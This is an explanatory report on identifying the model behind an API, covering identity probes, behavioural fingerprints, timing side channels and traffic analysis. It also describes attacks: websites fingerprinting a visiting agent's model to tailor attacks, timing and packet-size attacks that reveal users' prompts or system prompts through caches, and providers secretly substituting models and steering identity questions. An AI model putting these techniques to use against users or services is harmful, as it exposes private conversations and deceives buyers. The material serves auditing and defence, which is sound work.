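# Identifying the language model behind an API: prompt-and-completion fingerprints compared with timing and API-level signals

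## What an auditor can ask and what an API lets them see

Most people who use a large language model, a program that continues text, do not run it on their own machines. They send prompts to an endpoint, an address on a company's application programming interface (API), and pay by the amount of text. The endpoint returns completions under the model name the company claims. The reply alone does not prove that the name is correct, because the model stays on the company's computers. Model identification means finding out, from outside, which model is answering.

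Buyers want to know which model is behind an API because a provider can cut its costs by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it bills for, a practice known as substitution. Scientists who publish results under a model's name need the name to be right, and developers look for unlicensed copies of their models. Attackers may also want to identify a model. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) studies how a website could learn which model drives a visiting AI agent, which would let it choose an attack suited to that model. This report uses "auditor" for anyone trying to identify a model, whatever their motive.

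### From prompt to completion

Before the model does anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in the whole sequence and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary that could come next. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

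pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and as T approaches zero the top token's probability approaches 100%.

The serving software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a stop token or a length limit ends the completion. Many endpoints stream the result, sending each piece as it is generated. The caller then sees a delay before the first piece, called the time to first token, and shorter delays between later pieces, called the inter-token times. Because tokens are drawn at random, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor usually has to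 send more than one request and compare distributions of answers.

A model's architecture is the layout of its computation, including the number of layers, their width and the type of attention (the mechanism that lets each token draw on the ones before it). Its weights are the learned numbers that fill this layout, and one saved set of them is a checkpoint. Timing depends far more on the architecture, which largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, than on the weights, which determine which token scores highest. A company can train a checkpoint further and get a model that writes quite differently but does the same amount of work per token.

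A system prompt, text that a provider or application developer places ahead of the user's prompt, changes a model's logits, and so its answers, without changing its weights. Providers' sampling settings can also change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing endpoints from their text alone, starts from the fact that honest providers choose their own temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens at different thresholds and penalise repetition to different degrees, mostly without documenting these choices. Even one audited model's own developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 at its endpoint, making tokens that had already appeared less likely.

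### The serving chain

The client, which is the caller's program, sends the request. The request may first go to a relay, which passes it on to another endpoint. Gateways, routers, aggregators and resellers are all relays. One example is OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers one account for many models. Its listing for one model, *Ox Alpha* (2026), describes OpenRouter as routing requests to the model without being its "developer, owner, or provider". The provider runs the servers. Its inference software groups the request with those of other customers and runs the computation on graphics processors that hold a checkpoint in memory. The checkpoint may be quantized, with its weights stored at lower numerical precision to save memory and money.

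People who run a model on their own machines can record every part of the setup. For the models its researchers ran locally, *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) lists the name they requested, a hash (a short string computed from the files) that identifies the weights, the quantization, the version of the inference software, the graphics card and its driver. For GPT-5.2, which they reached through OpenAI's API, they could record only a dated model name.

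A difference that a caller measures can arise at any link in the serving chain. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) used one aggregator to compare providers that sell the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't attribute the quality gaps to any cause, because quantization, batching, sampling settings, software bugs, rate limits and the aggregator itself could each produce them.

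Some relays, known as shadow APIs, sell access to proprietary models without documenting the upstream route. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services in the code behind research papers. Eleven run on OneAPI or its derivative NewAPI, open-source packages that manage access keys, route requests and automatically retry failed ones. A customer of such a service cannot see where a request goes, or whether two consecutive requests go to the same place.

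### Attribution, verification, change detection and lineage

**Attribution** means deciding which of several known models is answering. On August 20, 2026, a free model named Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter from a developer who chose to stay anonymous. Developers who counted tokens found totals almost identical to those of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access*. OpenRouter now lists it as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, so the guess had the right family but not the exact variant. In March 2026, many people took another anonymous model, Hunter Alpha, for the unreleased DeepSeek V4, but it was an early test build from Xiaomi, as The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s* reported. No list of public models could have included it. A positive result therefore identifies only the closest candidate,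 and a negative result rules out only the models on the list.

**Verification** means deciding whether an endpoint serves the model it claims. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a statistical test. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the claimed model gives completion y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that q = p for every prompt the auditor cares about, and substitution means that they differ for at least one. Rejecting the null shows a difference, but a test that fails to reject it may have used too few requests to detect one.

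The definition of an honest endpoint is less settled than the formula suggests. *API-TAIL* replaces the single reference distribution with a set of legitimate configurations and tests whether any of them could have produced the answers. That seems closer to what a buyer wants to know, but widening the null can make cheating harder to detect, and whoever chooses the set partly determines the verdict. Cai and colleagues treat a version of the model quantized to eight bits as a substitute, while *API-TAIL* counts eight-bit weights as ordinary honest service and puts only four-bit weights in a separate category. An endpoint serving eight-bit weights could therefore fail one audit and pass the other without either auditor making a mistake.

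Zhang and colleagues measured Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, at 83.82% on Google's own endpoint and about 37% on the three shadow APIs they audited in depth. They conclude only that these endpoints do not reproduce the official one, because unstable operation could also lower a score. They claim evidence of substitution only where an endpoint's answers match a specific other model, as happened at some of the 24 endpoints they tested, and even then they say that a match supports a different identity without proving it. Substitution may also be partial, since a relay that uses mixed routing sends only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, treat estimating that fraction as a separate task.

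**Change detection** means deciding whether an endpoint still serves what it served before. It needs no trusted copy of the model, only a record of earlier behaviour. The crowd decision-making study shows what happens without such a record, even on a local machine. It collected answers from Gemma 4 E4B in April 2026 and looked up the hash of the model's weights on July 31. The model name it used can be pointed to new files at any time, so the July hash does not establish which weights gave the April answers. A remote caller has no hash to look up at all. A positive change test means that something differs between the two dates, perhaps the weights, the system prompt or the temperature. A negative result covers only those two dates, and the provider may have switched models and switched back in between.

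**Lineage** is whether one model derives from another. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, whatever further training or compression followed. In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, as its own. Within hours a developer who inspected API responses found the internal identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI, and said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute. Moonshot confirmed that the use was licensed, so derivation did not mean theft in this case. Composer 2 is still a different model from Kimi K2.5, and a verification test comparing them should report a difference.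 Models with no shared lineage have independent weights but can still resemble each other, because a developer can train one model on another's outputs without copying any parameters.

### Levels of access and kinds of evidence

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what the endpoint returns. Some endpoints return only text. Others add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits, for the chosen token and sometimes for the runners-up. In March 2025 Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 candidates for each token, three others for the top five, and Together.ai and Cohere for a single token. Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Such a list goes out of date quickly, and providers can restrict this access on purpose. Several large providers removed or restricted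 a parameter that lets callers raise or lower the scores of tokens they select, after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct full logits.

The highest level of access is having the weights, which lets an auditor run the model and inspect its internals. Shao and colleagues call this white-box access and everything short of it black-box. An auditor may have a different level of access to the suspect endpoint than to the reference, the trusted endpoint or local copy they compare it with. *API-TAIL* needs only text from the suspect endpoint, but it needs the full weights of the claimed model to compute how surprising each returned answer would be coming from that model. That works for Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. For a proprietary model, the best available reference is usually the developer's own endpoint, which is also a black box.

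An auditor can use three kinds of evidence. Response times are a side channel, meaning that they leak information through how a system runs and not through its output. API-level signals are whatever the endpoint reports or leaks besides the text, such as log-probabilities, token counts, error messages or a stray identifier like Cursor's. The third kind is the answers. The auditor sends probes, which are prompts meant to reveal something about the model, and records how often each answer comes back. This record is a behavioural fingerprint, as distinct from a secret mark that a developer implants before release. When Yan and colleagues asked each model 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash returned red every time, and GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 returned blue every time. Auditors usually prefer answers to timing, perhaps partly because every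 link in the serving chain adds its own delay, while most links don't change the text.

### Why asking the model its name fails

The easiest probe is to ask, "What model are you?" The model has no label to look up, so it generates the reply like any other completion, giving whichever name its training and system prompt make likely. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogues the resulting errors, including models that claim to be another model and models that credit another company with creating them.

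Newer models still misidentify themselves. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models ten times each, through their APIs, which model they were. Of the 250 answers, 20 named the exact model, and all 20 came from Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 56.4% were correct but gave only a series, family or vendor. The remaining 35.6% were wrong, and most of those named a different vendor's model. Claude-Sonnet-5 said it was GPT-5 in all ten trials, so consistency does not show that an answer is true. The study treated the model name in the API request as correct, so it could not distinguish a model that misidentified itself from a substituted one, and neither can an auditor who asks the same question.

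Agents do little better when a form asks them to name their model. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) set traps that ask a calling agent to declare its model, and 7,854 of 16,925 declarations (46%) gave the wrong name. Some of these errors come from carelessness rather than confusion, since the ten most common false names include a single letter and the name of the agent software.

Asking a model indirectly what it is can make its answer less reliable. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the identity question inside stories, puzzles and images, with up to three follow-ups, and counted how often a model flatly claimed a wrong identity. The rate ranged from near zero for GPT-5.4-Nano to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. The prompts were designed to cause errors, so these rates don't reflect ordinary use. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, which suggests that answers can change a lot between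 releases.

Some evidence suggests that models can identify their own family when asked. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the correct family name in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. Cai and colleagues likewise got family and developer names from the open-weight models they questioned, but almost no reliable information about size or quantization. Asking may distinguish a Gemma from a Llama if nobody interferes with the answers. It cannot distinguish the large version of a model from the small one, and much of the financial incentive to substitute models comes from that difference.

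A provider can easily interfere with identity questions. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", the accuracy of these questions fell sharply for all of them, although a model occasionally contradicted the instruction and named its real maker. A dishonest provider can also detect identity questions, send them to the genuine model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. This works against any fixed set of prompts the provider can recognise.

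## Identifying a model from the timing of its responses

Models of different sizes run at different speeds, so an auditor can time the responses to ordinary requests and compare the pattern with patterns recorded from known models. The auditor needs no special prompts and doesn't have to read the answers. Ordinary requests are also harder for a dishonest provider to single out than questions about identity. Someone who only watches the connection, such as a network operator, can collect similar measurements, because encryption hides the contents of network packets but not their timing or size.

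### Where the time goes

The total latency of a request is roughly

total latency ≈ network delay + queueing + prompt processing + (output tokens × time per token)

Network delay is the time the request and the answer spend in transit. Queueing is the wait until the provider's scheduler fits the request in among other customers' requests. Prompt processing, or prefill, is the computation over the whole prompt that must finish before the model can produce its first token.

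*HARISSA* (2026), a paper on self-checks for locally run models, measured prompt-processing time and time per generated token for six models on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card, running one request at a time. Qwen 3.5 2B took 44 milliseconds to process a prompt and 7.9 milliseconds to generate each token, while Qwen 3.5 27B took 223 and 49.6 milliseconds. A 200-token answer therefore takes about 1.6 seconds from the smaller model and 10.1 seconds from the larger one, which makes them easy to tell apart. Models of similar size are much closer; Cogito v1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B took 28.0 and 30.5 milliseconds per token, a difference of 9%.

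A remote caller cannot observe the four parts separately, but can come close by streaming the response. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) defines time to first token as queueing plus prompt processing, and a caller's own measurement also includes network delay. The gaps between later pieces give the time per token, and a steady network delay does not change them because it shifts every piece equally. The two measurements also depend on different hardware limits: arithmetic speed limits prompt processing, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, mainly limits generation. Total latency combines all of these, so *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a comparison of hosted APIs, reports time to first token separately from speed, which it calculates as output tokens divided by the generation time after the first token.

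Time to first token is a poor guide to the model when the model reasons before it answers. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) recorded median delays on multiple-choice questions for OpenAI's GPT-5 family at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before replying. At minimal effort, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 took 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 seconds on one set of questions, so the delay hardly distinguished the smallest model from the largest. At high effort, GPT-5 took 22.3 seconds. An auditor who doesn't control for this setting could easily mistake a change in reasoning effort for a change of model.

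Server load adds noise to response times. In July 2025, *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) timed API calls to models from several companies, keeping the question fixed and varying the answer from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Latency rose with answer length, as the formula predicts, but with visible scatter. On Together AI, paying for dedicated capacity reduced the scatter compared with the ordinary shared service, which suggests that other customers' requests cause a good part of the scatter.

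An auditor can also isolate prompt processing. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes an attack, NightVision, that sends very long prompts and asks for almost no output, so that prompt processing dominates the runtime. It models that runtime as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt length and d the model's width. The attacker first fits β and α on reference models whose layers and width are known. For the target, the attacker takes an estimate of the width from a separate step and measures how steeply runtime grows with ℓ²·d. Dividing that slope by β, with a correction factor, gives the number of layers. The result describes an architecture and not a particular checkpoint.

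### From arrival times to a model name

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, turned the pattern of gaps into a full identification procedure:

1. Send varied prompts to every candidate model, stream the answers, and record the size and arrival time of each incoming packet.
2. Subtract consecutive arrival times to get the gaps.
3. Slide a half-second window along the recording in steps of 0.1 seconds, and summarise each window in 36 numbers, such as the average gap, the regularity of the gaps, the highest burst rate and the correlation between packet size and time.
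4. Train a classifier on these summaries, labelled with the model that produced them. The team used a neural network that takes 128 consecutive windows at a time, or about 13 seconds of traffic.
5. Record a new trace, summarise it in the same way, and take the candidate to which the classifier gives the highest probability.

The team first tried identifying models by their timing on 16 small open-weight models from five families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, running on the same graphics card. With the client on the same machine, the mean time between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B, and the standard deviation was never more than 1.2 milliseconds. When six of the models had to repeat an identical text, their timing patterns still differed, so the differences did not come from the wording.

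Hardware matters just as much. On the machine's CPU, the same models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token. Alhazbi and colleagues argue that this is manageable because production hardware rarely changes and the auditor can recalibrate when it does. That is reasonable for someone who runs the servers, but a customer of a remote API usually cannot tell when the hardware has changed.

Sending responses over a network makes the gaps between tokens more variable. Over a local network, the average gap grew by less than a millisecond, but the standard deviation rose to between 5 and 9.4 milliseconds, roughly as large as the gaps. With the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, average gaps were between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and every model's standard deviation was larger than its average. Much of the increase probably comes from several tokens arriving in one packet, since a constant delay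 would leave the gaps unchanged. The averages still roughly followed model size, with Llama 3.2 1B lowest and Gemma 2 9B highest. But a single gap carried almost no information about the model, so a classifier has to combine many.

Pooling worked only after the summarising step. A neural network trained on the raw gaps and sizes memorised its training data and failed on held-out data. With the 36 summaries, the classifier's F1 score over the internet was above 0.85 for most of the 16 models. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's identifications that are right, with recall, the share of a model's traces that it identifies correctly. The score was lower for the Phi models, at about 0.6 to 0.7, and the classifier sometimes confused Phi-3 3.8B with Phi-3.5 3.8B.

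Ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were a harder test, because the team controlled neither the servers nor the load. The team trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model. The average F1, weighted by the amount of data for each model, was 85% on traffic from another day, 74% on traffic from another country and 71% on traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) server in Germany. These scores are well above the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten models. But many of the errors confused models from the same company, and much of the incentive to substitute one model for another is within a company's own range. Through the VPN, for example, the classifier tended to mix up ChatGPT-4o Mini with ChatGPT-4.

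The experiment is limited evidence about APIs because the team used the companies' chat websites, which can package traffic differently. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of what encrypted streams leak, found that OpenAI and some other providers pad packets with filler only on their web chat, while their APIs put a varying number of tokens in each packet. The 85% also does not measure timing alone, because the 36 summaries include packet sizes.

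Alhazbi and colleagues had in mind a buyer who suspects that a supposedly original model is someone else's, resold through a relay that blocks questions about identity. Timing helps this buyer because it doesn't rely on identifying prompts that the relay could filter. But the method's ability to work on encrypted traffic doesn't help a buyer who can already read the answers. That ability is more useful to an outside observer, such as a security team that wants to know which model an application on its network is using.

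### How much of the signal is timing

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured the contribution of timing directly. They ran ten open-weight models on one server with two NVIDIA H100 graphics cards and sent each model 60 prompts in each of 100 sessions, for 60,000 interactions in total. They reduced each trace to 168 features and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each model, was 97.7%. This setting is easier than the public internet because the candidate models ran on known hardware and they recorded the traffic at the client's own network interface.

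A separate run, with one session for each pair of model and prompt, compared types of features. All 168 together gave 95.7%.

| Features | Number | Accuracy using only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Packet order | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

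Timing features alone identified the model correctly in two thirds of cases, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Removing the dedicated timing features did not reduce accuracy, so they add nothing that the other features lack. Those other features still contain some timing information, because the burst features include how long each burst (an unbroken run of packets travelling in the same direction) lasts and how far apart bursts are. Median gaps ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across the ten models, and the distributions overlapped.

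The strongest features may come from the serving software rather than the model. The size of the smallest burst in a response almost never varied within a model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest it reflects how the serving software formats or ends a stream, or the metadata it attaches. For instance, if the software repeated the model's name in every chunk, the length of the name would be enough to distinguish some models. An auditor who calls the API can read this formatting and metadata directly, and a provider can change them without changing the model.

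Accuracy also fell, from 93.2% to 69.5%, when the team added instructions before and after each prompt without changing the task. Changing the temperature lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the value. Neither change should matter much to a classifier that measures only how long each token takes, so the classifier had evidently also learned the shape of the answers, including their length, formatting and word lengths, all of which show up in the packets. This may also be how it separated two models that share the Qwen3-14B backbone. A traffic fingerprint therefore partly reflects the model's behaviour, which an auditor with access to the text can observe directly.

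The method's accuracy fell only from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty. With a simpler set of 35 features, mostly totals and averages of timing and packet size, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8%.

### Timing the actions of a browser agent

Timing seems to work better when an observer sees a model's actions and not its text. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) considers the same situation as *CAPTA*, in which a website tries to identify a visiting agent's model. In its experiments, 14 models answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon through the same browser-control software, or harness. A script in each page logged clicks, scrolls and keypresses with their times. The classifier used 41 features of each visit, and its F1, averaged over the models, was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks. Nearly all of its most influential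 features measured timing: how much the pauses between actions varied, the average time between clicks, and the delay before the first action.

Each of these pauses covers a full cycle in which the agent takes a screenshot, reasons and acts, so unlike an inter-token time, it also depends on how much the model generates before acting. Nine of the 14 models ran on the researchers' own machines and the other five through APIs, which may explain some of the difference in tempo.

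The team checked whether the classifier was recognising the serving software instead of the model. It served three open-weight models through two different inference engines, trained the classifier on one engine and tested it on the other. Timing features alone still achieved F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for features describing what the agents did, such as where they clicked and which keys they pressed. The comparison covers only three models, and the team did not vary the type of graphics card or the location of the servers.

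Other changes mattered much more. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one harness and tested on another scored 0.10 to 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both harnesses raised the score to at least 0.74. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on undelayed visits. Retraining on delayed visits restored most of it, partly because the classifier relied more on click positions and key usage. A website operator can collect delayed visits for retraining by running its own agents with similar delays, but an auditor of a remote API may not know what delays the provider adds.

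The classifier was also weak at detecting models that were missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, slightly better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training, scored below chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

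### Attacks that use timing to learn what users typed

Much of the research on response times is about attackers who know or assume which model is running and want to learn what a user is discussing with it. Some of these attacks are very accurate, but their accuracy doesn't show how well timing identifies a model.

Many timing attacks exploit speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one step, keeping the ones it accepts. Predictable text therefore comes out faster than difficult text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used these differences on open-source systems to determine whether an encrypted conversation concerned medical advice or coding, with precision above 90%. On production systems they could distinguish particular messages. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When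 Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes, which reveal roughly how many drafted tokens the large model accepted at each step. They identified which of 50 medical questions a user had asked with 78% to 100% accuracy at a low temperature, depending on the decoding method. *Whisper Leak* (2025) combined packet sizes and times to detect conversations on sensitive topics, and tested 28 models.

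These attacks still matter to an auditor because they show that a model's speed can depend on the prompt. Carlini and Nasr found that the April 2024 release of GPT-4-turbo answered easy prompts twice as fast as hard ones, whereas the June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered both at the same speed. In the *HARISSA* measurements, the speeds of Qwen 3.5 2B and 4B also differ by about a factor of two. An auditor therefore has to send the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and the reference. A new release of the serving software can also change the result, even if the weights stay the same.

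Timing records can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on the first day and repeated it for a month. It kept working on Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet and slowly got worse on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 it dropped abruptly to chance at the end of the month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Alhazbi and colleagues' test on "another day" does not cover such a change.

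Shared prompt caches also leak information through timing. Many providers store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request starts with the same text, which shortens the time to first token. An attacker can recover system prompts or other customers' text by sending guesses and watching for unusually quick replies. An auditor who repeats a probe may trigger the same cache, making the second reply start sooner than the first even though the model has not changed.

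## Why timing struggles to separate models with the same architecture

A relay might advertise an official release but serve a version that someone else has trained further. The two checkpoints share an architecture and differ only in the values of their weights. An auditor can learn very little from their response times, because the graphics processor does the same amount of work for both. This may explain why Alhazbi and colleagues' classifier sometimes confused Phi-3 3.8B with Phi-3.5 3.8B, two models of the same size and family. But the argument has exceptions, and one recent experiment seems to contradict it.

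### Why the values of the weights hardly affect speed

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a list of m numbers by an m × n table of weights takes m × n multiplications, whatever the numbers are. Standard routines don't skip multiplications by zero or finish easy ones early. So the time depends on the sizes of the matrices, the number format, the hardware and the software.

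Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how input values affect power and speed. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, multiplying 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of random values drew 67% more power than multiplying matrices that each repeated a single value (398 watts against 239), probably because more transistors switch when the inputs keep changing. Speed fell by only about 4%, from 19.4 to 18.6 trillion operations per second. On a CPU, power rose by 19% and execution time hardly changed.

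This comparison is deliberately extreme. No trained model has weight matrices full of one repeated number, so two real checkpoints should differ by much less than 4%. But the test used 64-bit numbers, and language models usually run at 16 bits or fewer. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on training large models, also notes that multiplication time varies with the numbers multiplied, which could matter when serving a model. Its measurements come from training, so they don't show how large the effect would be on a live endpoint. The effect of the weights on speed is therefore probably small but may not be zero.

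Even a real timing difference of 1% or 2% would not help someone calling an API identify the model. Bhalachandra and colleagues cite earlier work that found variation of up to 15% between runs and up to 20% between processors, mainly because manufacturing differences make chips of the same type run at different frequencies. An auditor who found a 2% gap between an endpoint and the reference could not tell whether the weights or the chip had caused it.

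### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 28 GB. To generate one token, the graphics card has to read all the weights from its memory. At 3 TB per second, that takes

28 GB ÷ 3,000 GB/s ≈ 9.3 milliseconds

A real server also does the arithmetic and reads stored results from earlier tokens, but the time this takes depends on the architecture and the load, not on the values of the weights. If the developer trains the model for another month, the new checkpoint still takes up 28 GB and needs about 9.3 milliseconds per token. Collecting more measurements doesn't help distinguish the two checkpoints, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same number for both.

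The answers can be very different. Suppose an auditor asks both checkpoints to pick a number from 1 to 10, and the original answers "7" 60% of the time while the further-trained one does so 35% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a shift of about 1 in the logit of "7" relative to the alternatives is enough to cause this. If 50 answers from each model match those rates, then

z = (0.60 − 0.35) / √(0.475 × 0.525 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.5

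where 0.475 is the share of "7" in all the answers together. If the two models answered alike, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in 80 comparisons. The observed shares vary from one test to the next, so with 50 answers each the auditor would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 only about 70% of the time. In this case, though, collecting more answers does help.

### What timing revealed about earlier networks

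Before large language models became common, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) timed image-recognition networks on CPUs in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*. A layer's execution time rose in proportion to its number of multiplications, and total time rose in proportion to the number of layers. They trained a regression model on networks of known depth to predict an unknown network's depth from its total time. Knowing the depth narrowed the search for a substitute network, which came within 5% of the target's accuracy. Timing supplied only the depth, so they trained the substitute to match the target's answers to make it behave like the target.

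In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) trained 15 copies of each of 27 image-classification architectures, so that the copies differed only in their weights. They timed ten copies of each through an API and recorded each architecture's range from fastest to slowest response. For each of the remaining 135 models, they listed every architecture whose range included that model's time. The list included the correct architecture for 98.5% of these models, so the ranges carried over to weights the researchers had not timed. This fits the argument that timing struggles to separate models with the same architecture but doesn't prove it, since a wide range will include almost any time, and several architectures had overlapping ranges.

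Shukla and colleagues concluded that timing alone could not identify a model, so they used the model's answers to choose among the architectures on the list. They sent adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier mislabel them, because architectures tend to mislabel them in different ways. With five images and a majority vote, they identified the architecture correctly 88.8% of the time on average.

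The same pattern appears in language models. The runtime formula in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* includes the number of layers, the width and the prompt length, but has no term for the values of the weights. A single fitted slope worked reasonably well for most models above 3 billion parameters, even though they came from different developers. The Qwen 3.5 family needed its own slope because of an architectural difference: some of its layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. However, the estimated number of layers was off by about 50% on average for these larger models, so the experiment cannot rule out a small effect of the weights.

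*Leaky Nets* (2021) describes an attack that recovers a neural network's individual weights from power and timing measurements on embedded processors. The attack finds the input at which a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, then solves for the weights. Some activation functions also take longer for some values than for others. The *Leaky Nets* attack depends on observing individual steps of the computation, but an API caller sees only the combined time of billions of operations.

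### When checkpoints of one architecture run at different speeds

Speculative decoding makes speed depend on the text, as the timing attacks on users' prompts showed. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, treat generation as a series of cycles. In each one, the small model drafts k tokens and the large model checks them together. If each drafted token has a probability α of being acceptable to the large model, a cycle produces on average

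E = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. Further training can change α, because the new checkpoint may agree less often with a draft model made for the original. With four drafted tokens per cycle, a fall in α from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces E from about 2.8 to 2.3. Each cycle takes as long as before, but each token now takes about 20% longer.

An auditor could measure a difference of 20%, but would struggle to attribute it to the weights. Kong and colleagues set the acceptance rates artificially, so their experiments don't show how much α differs between real checkpoints. They also found that the benefit of speculation usually shrinks as the server gets busier. In their model, the latency of a request is

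L = C₁ / (1 − R · C₂)

where R is the number of requests per second, C₁ is the cost that doesn't depend on load and C₂ is the cost that does. A server at half the request rate at which this formula breaks down takes twice as long as an idle one, and at three quarters it takes four times as long. The auditor would have to know the load, the draft model and the draft length.

The timing signal also comes from the text. Carlini and Nasr's attack works on a single model, whose weights stay fixed while the predictability of its answers changes. An auditor who can read the answers doesn't need to infer their predictability from their speed.

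Mixture-of-experts models are a more direct exception. Some of their layers are divided into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Two checkpoints can route the same token differently, which can change how evenly the work is spread across graphics cards. *PathMark* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) uses this to build a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, by training models so that a secret trigger in the prompt sends every token through the same few experts in certain layers. On a Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts model running on eight graphics cards, this increased latency by 8.0% with four marked layers and by 19.1% with twelve, because the cards holding those experts became a bottleneck.

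This shows that weights can affect timing, but the routing was far from normal. With the trigger, the chosen experts received about 95.5% of the routing probability, compared with 6.4% in an unmarked model. There is no obvious reason for ordinary further training to concentrate tokens like this. On ordinary prompts, the marked model chose its experts about as often as the original did, so it should run at a similar speed. The timing check therefore helps an owner who planted the trigger, and Gao and colleagues call it exploratory.

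Smaller differences in routing could still affect timing on a lightly loaded server. Kong and colleagues estimate the fraction of experts in use as 1 − (1 − m/M)^T, where each token uses m of M experts and the server processes T tokens together. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts, one token activates about 6% of them, and 64 tokens activate about 98%. The formula assumes that the router is equally likely to choose any expert, in which case two checkpoints with the same architecture take the same time to run. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, so the fraction in use may differ between checkpoints at low load, but the difference should fade once nearly all the experts are active.

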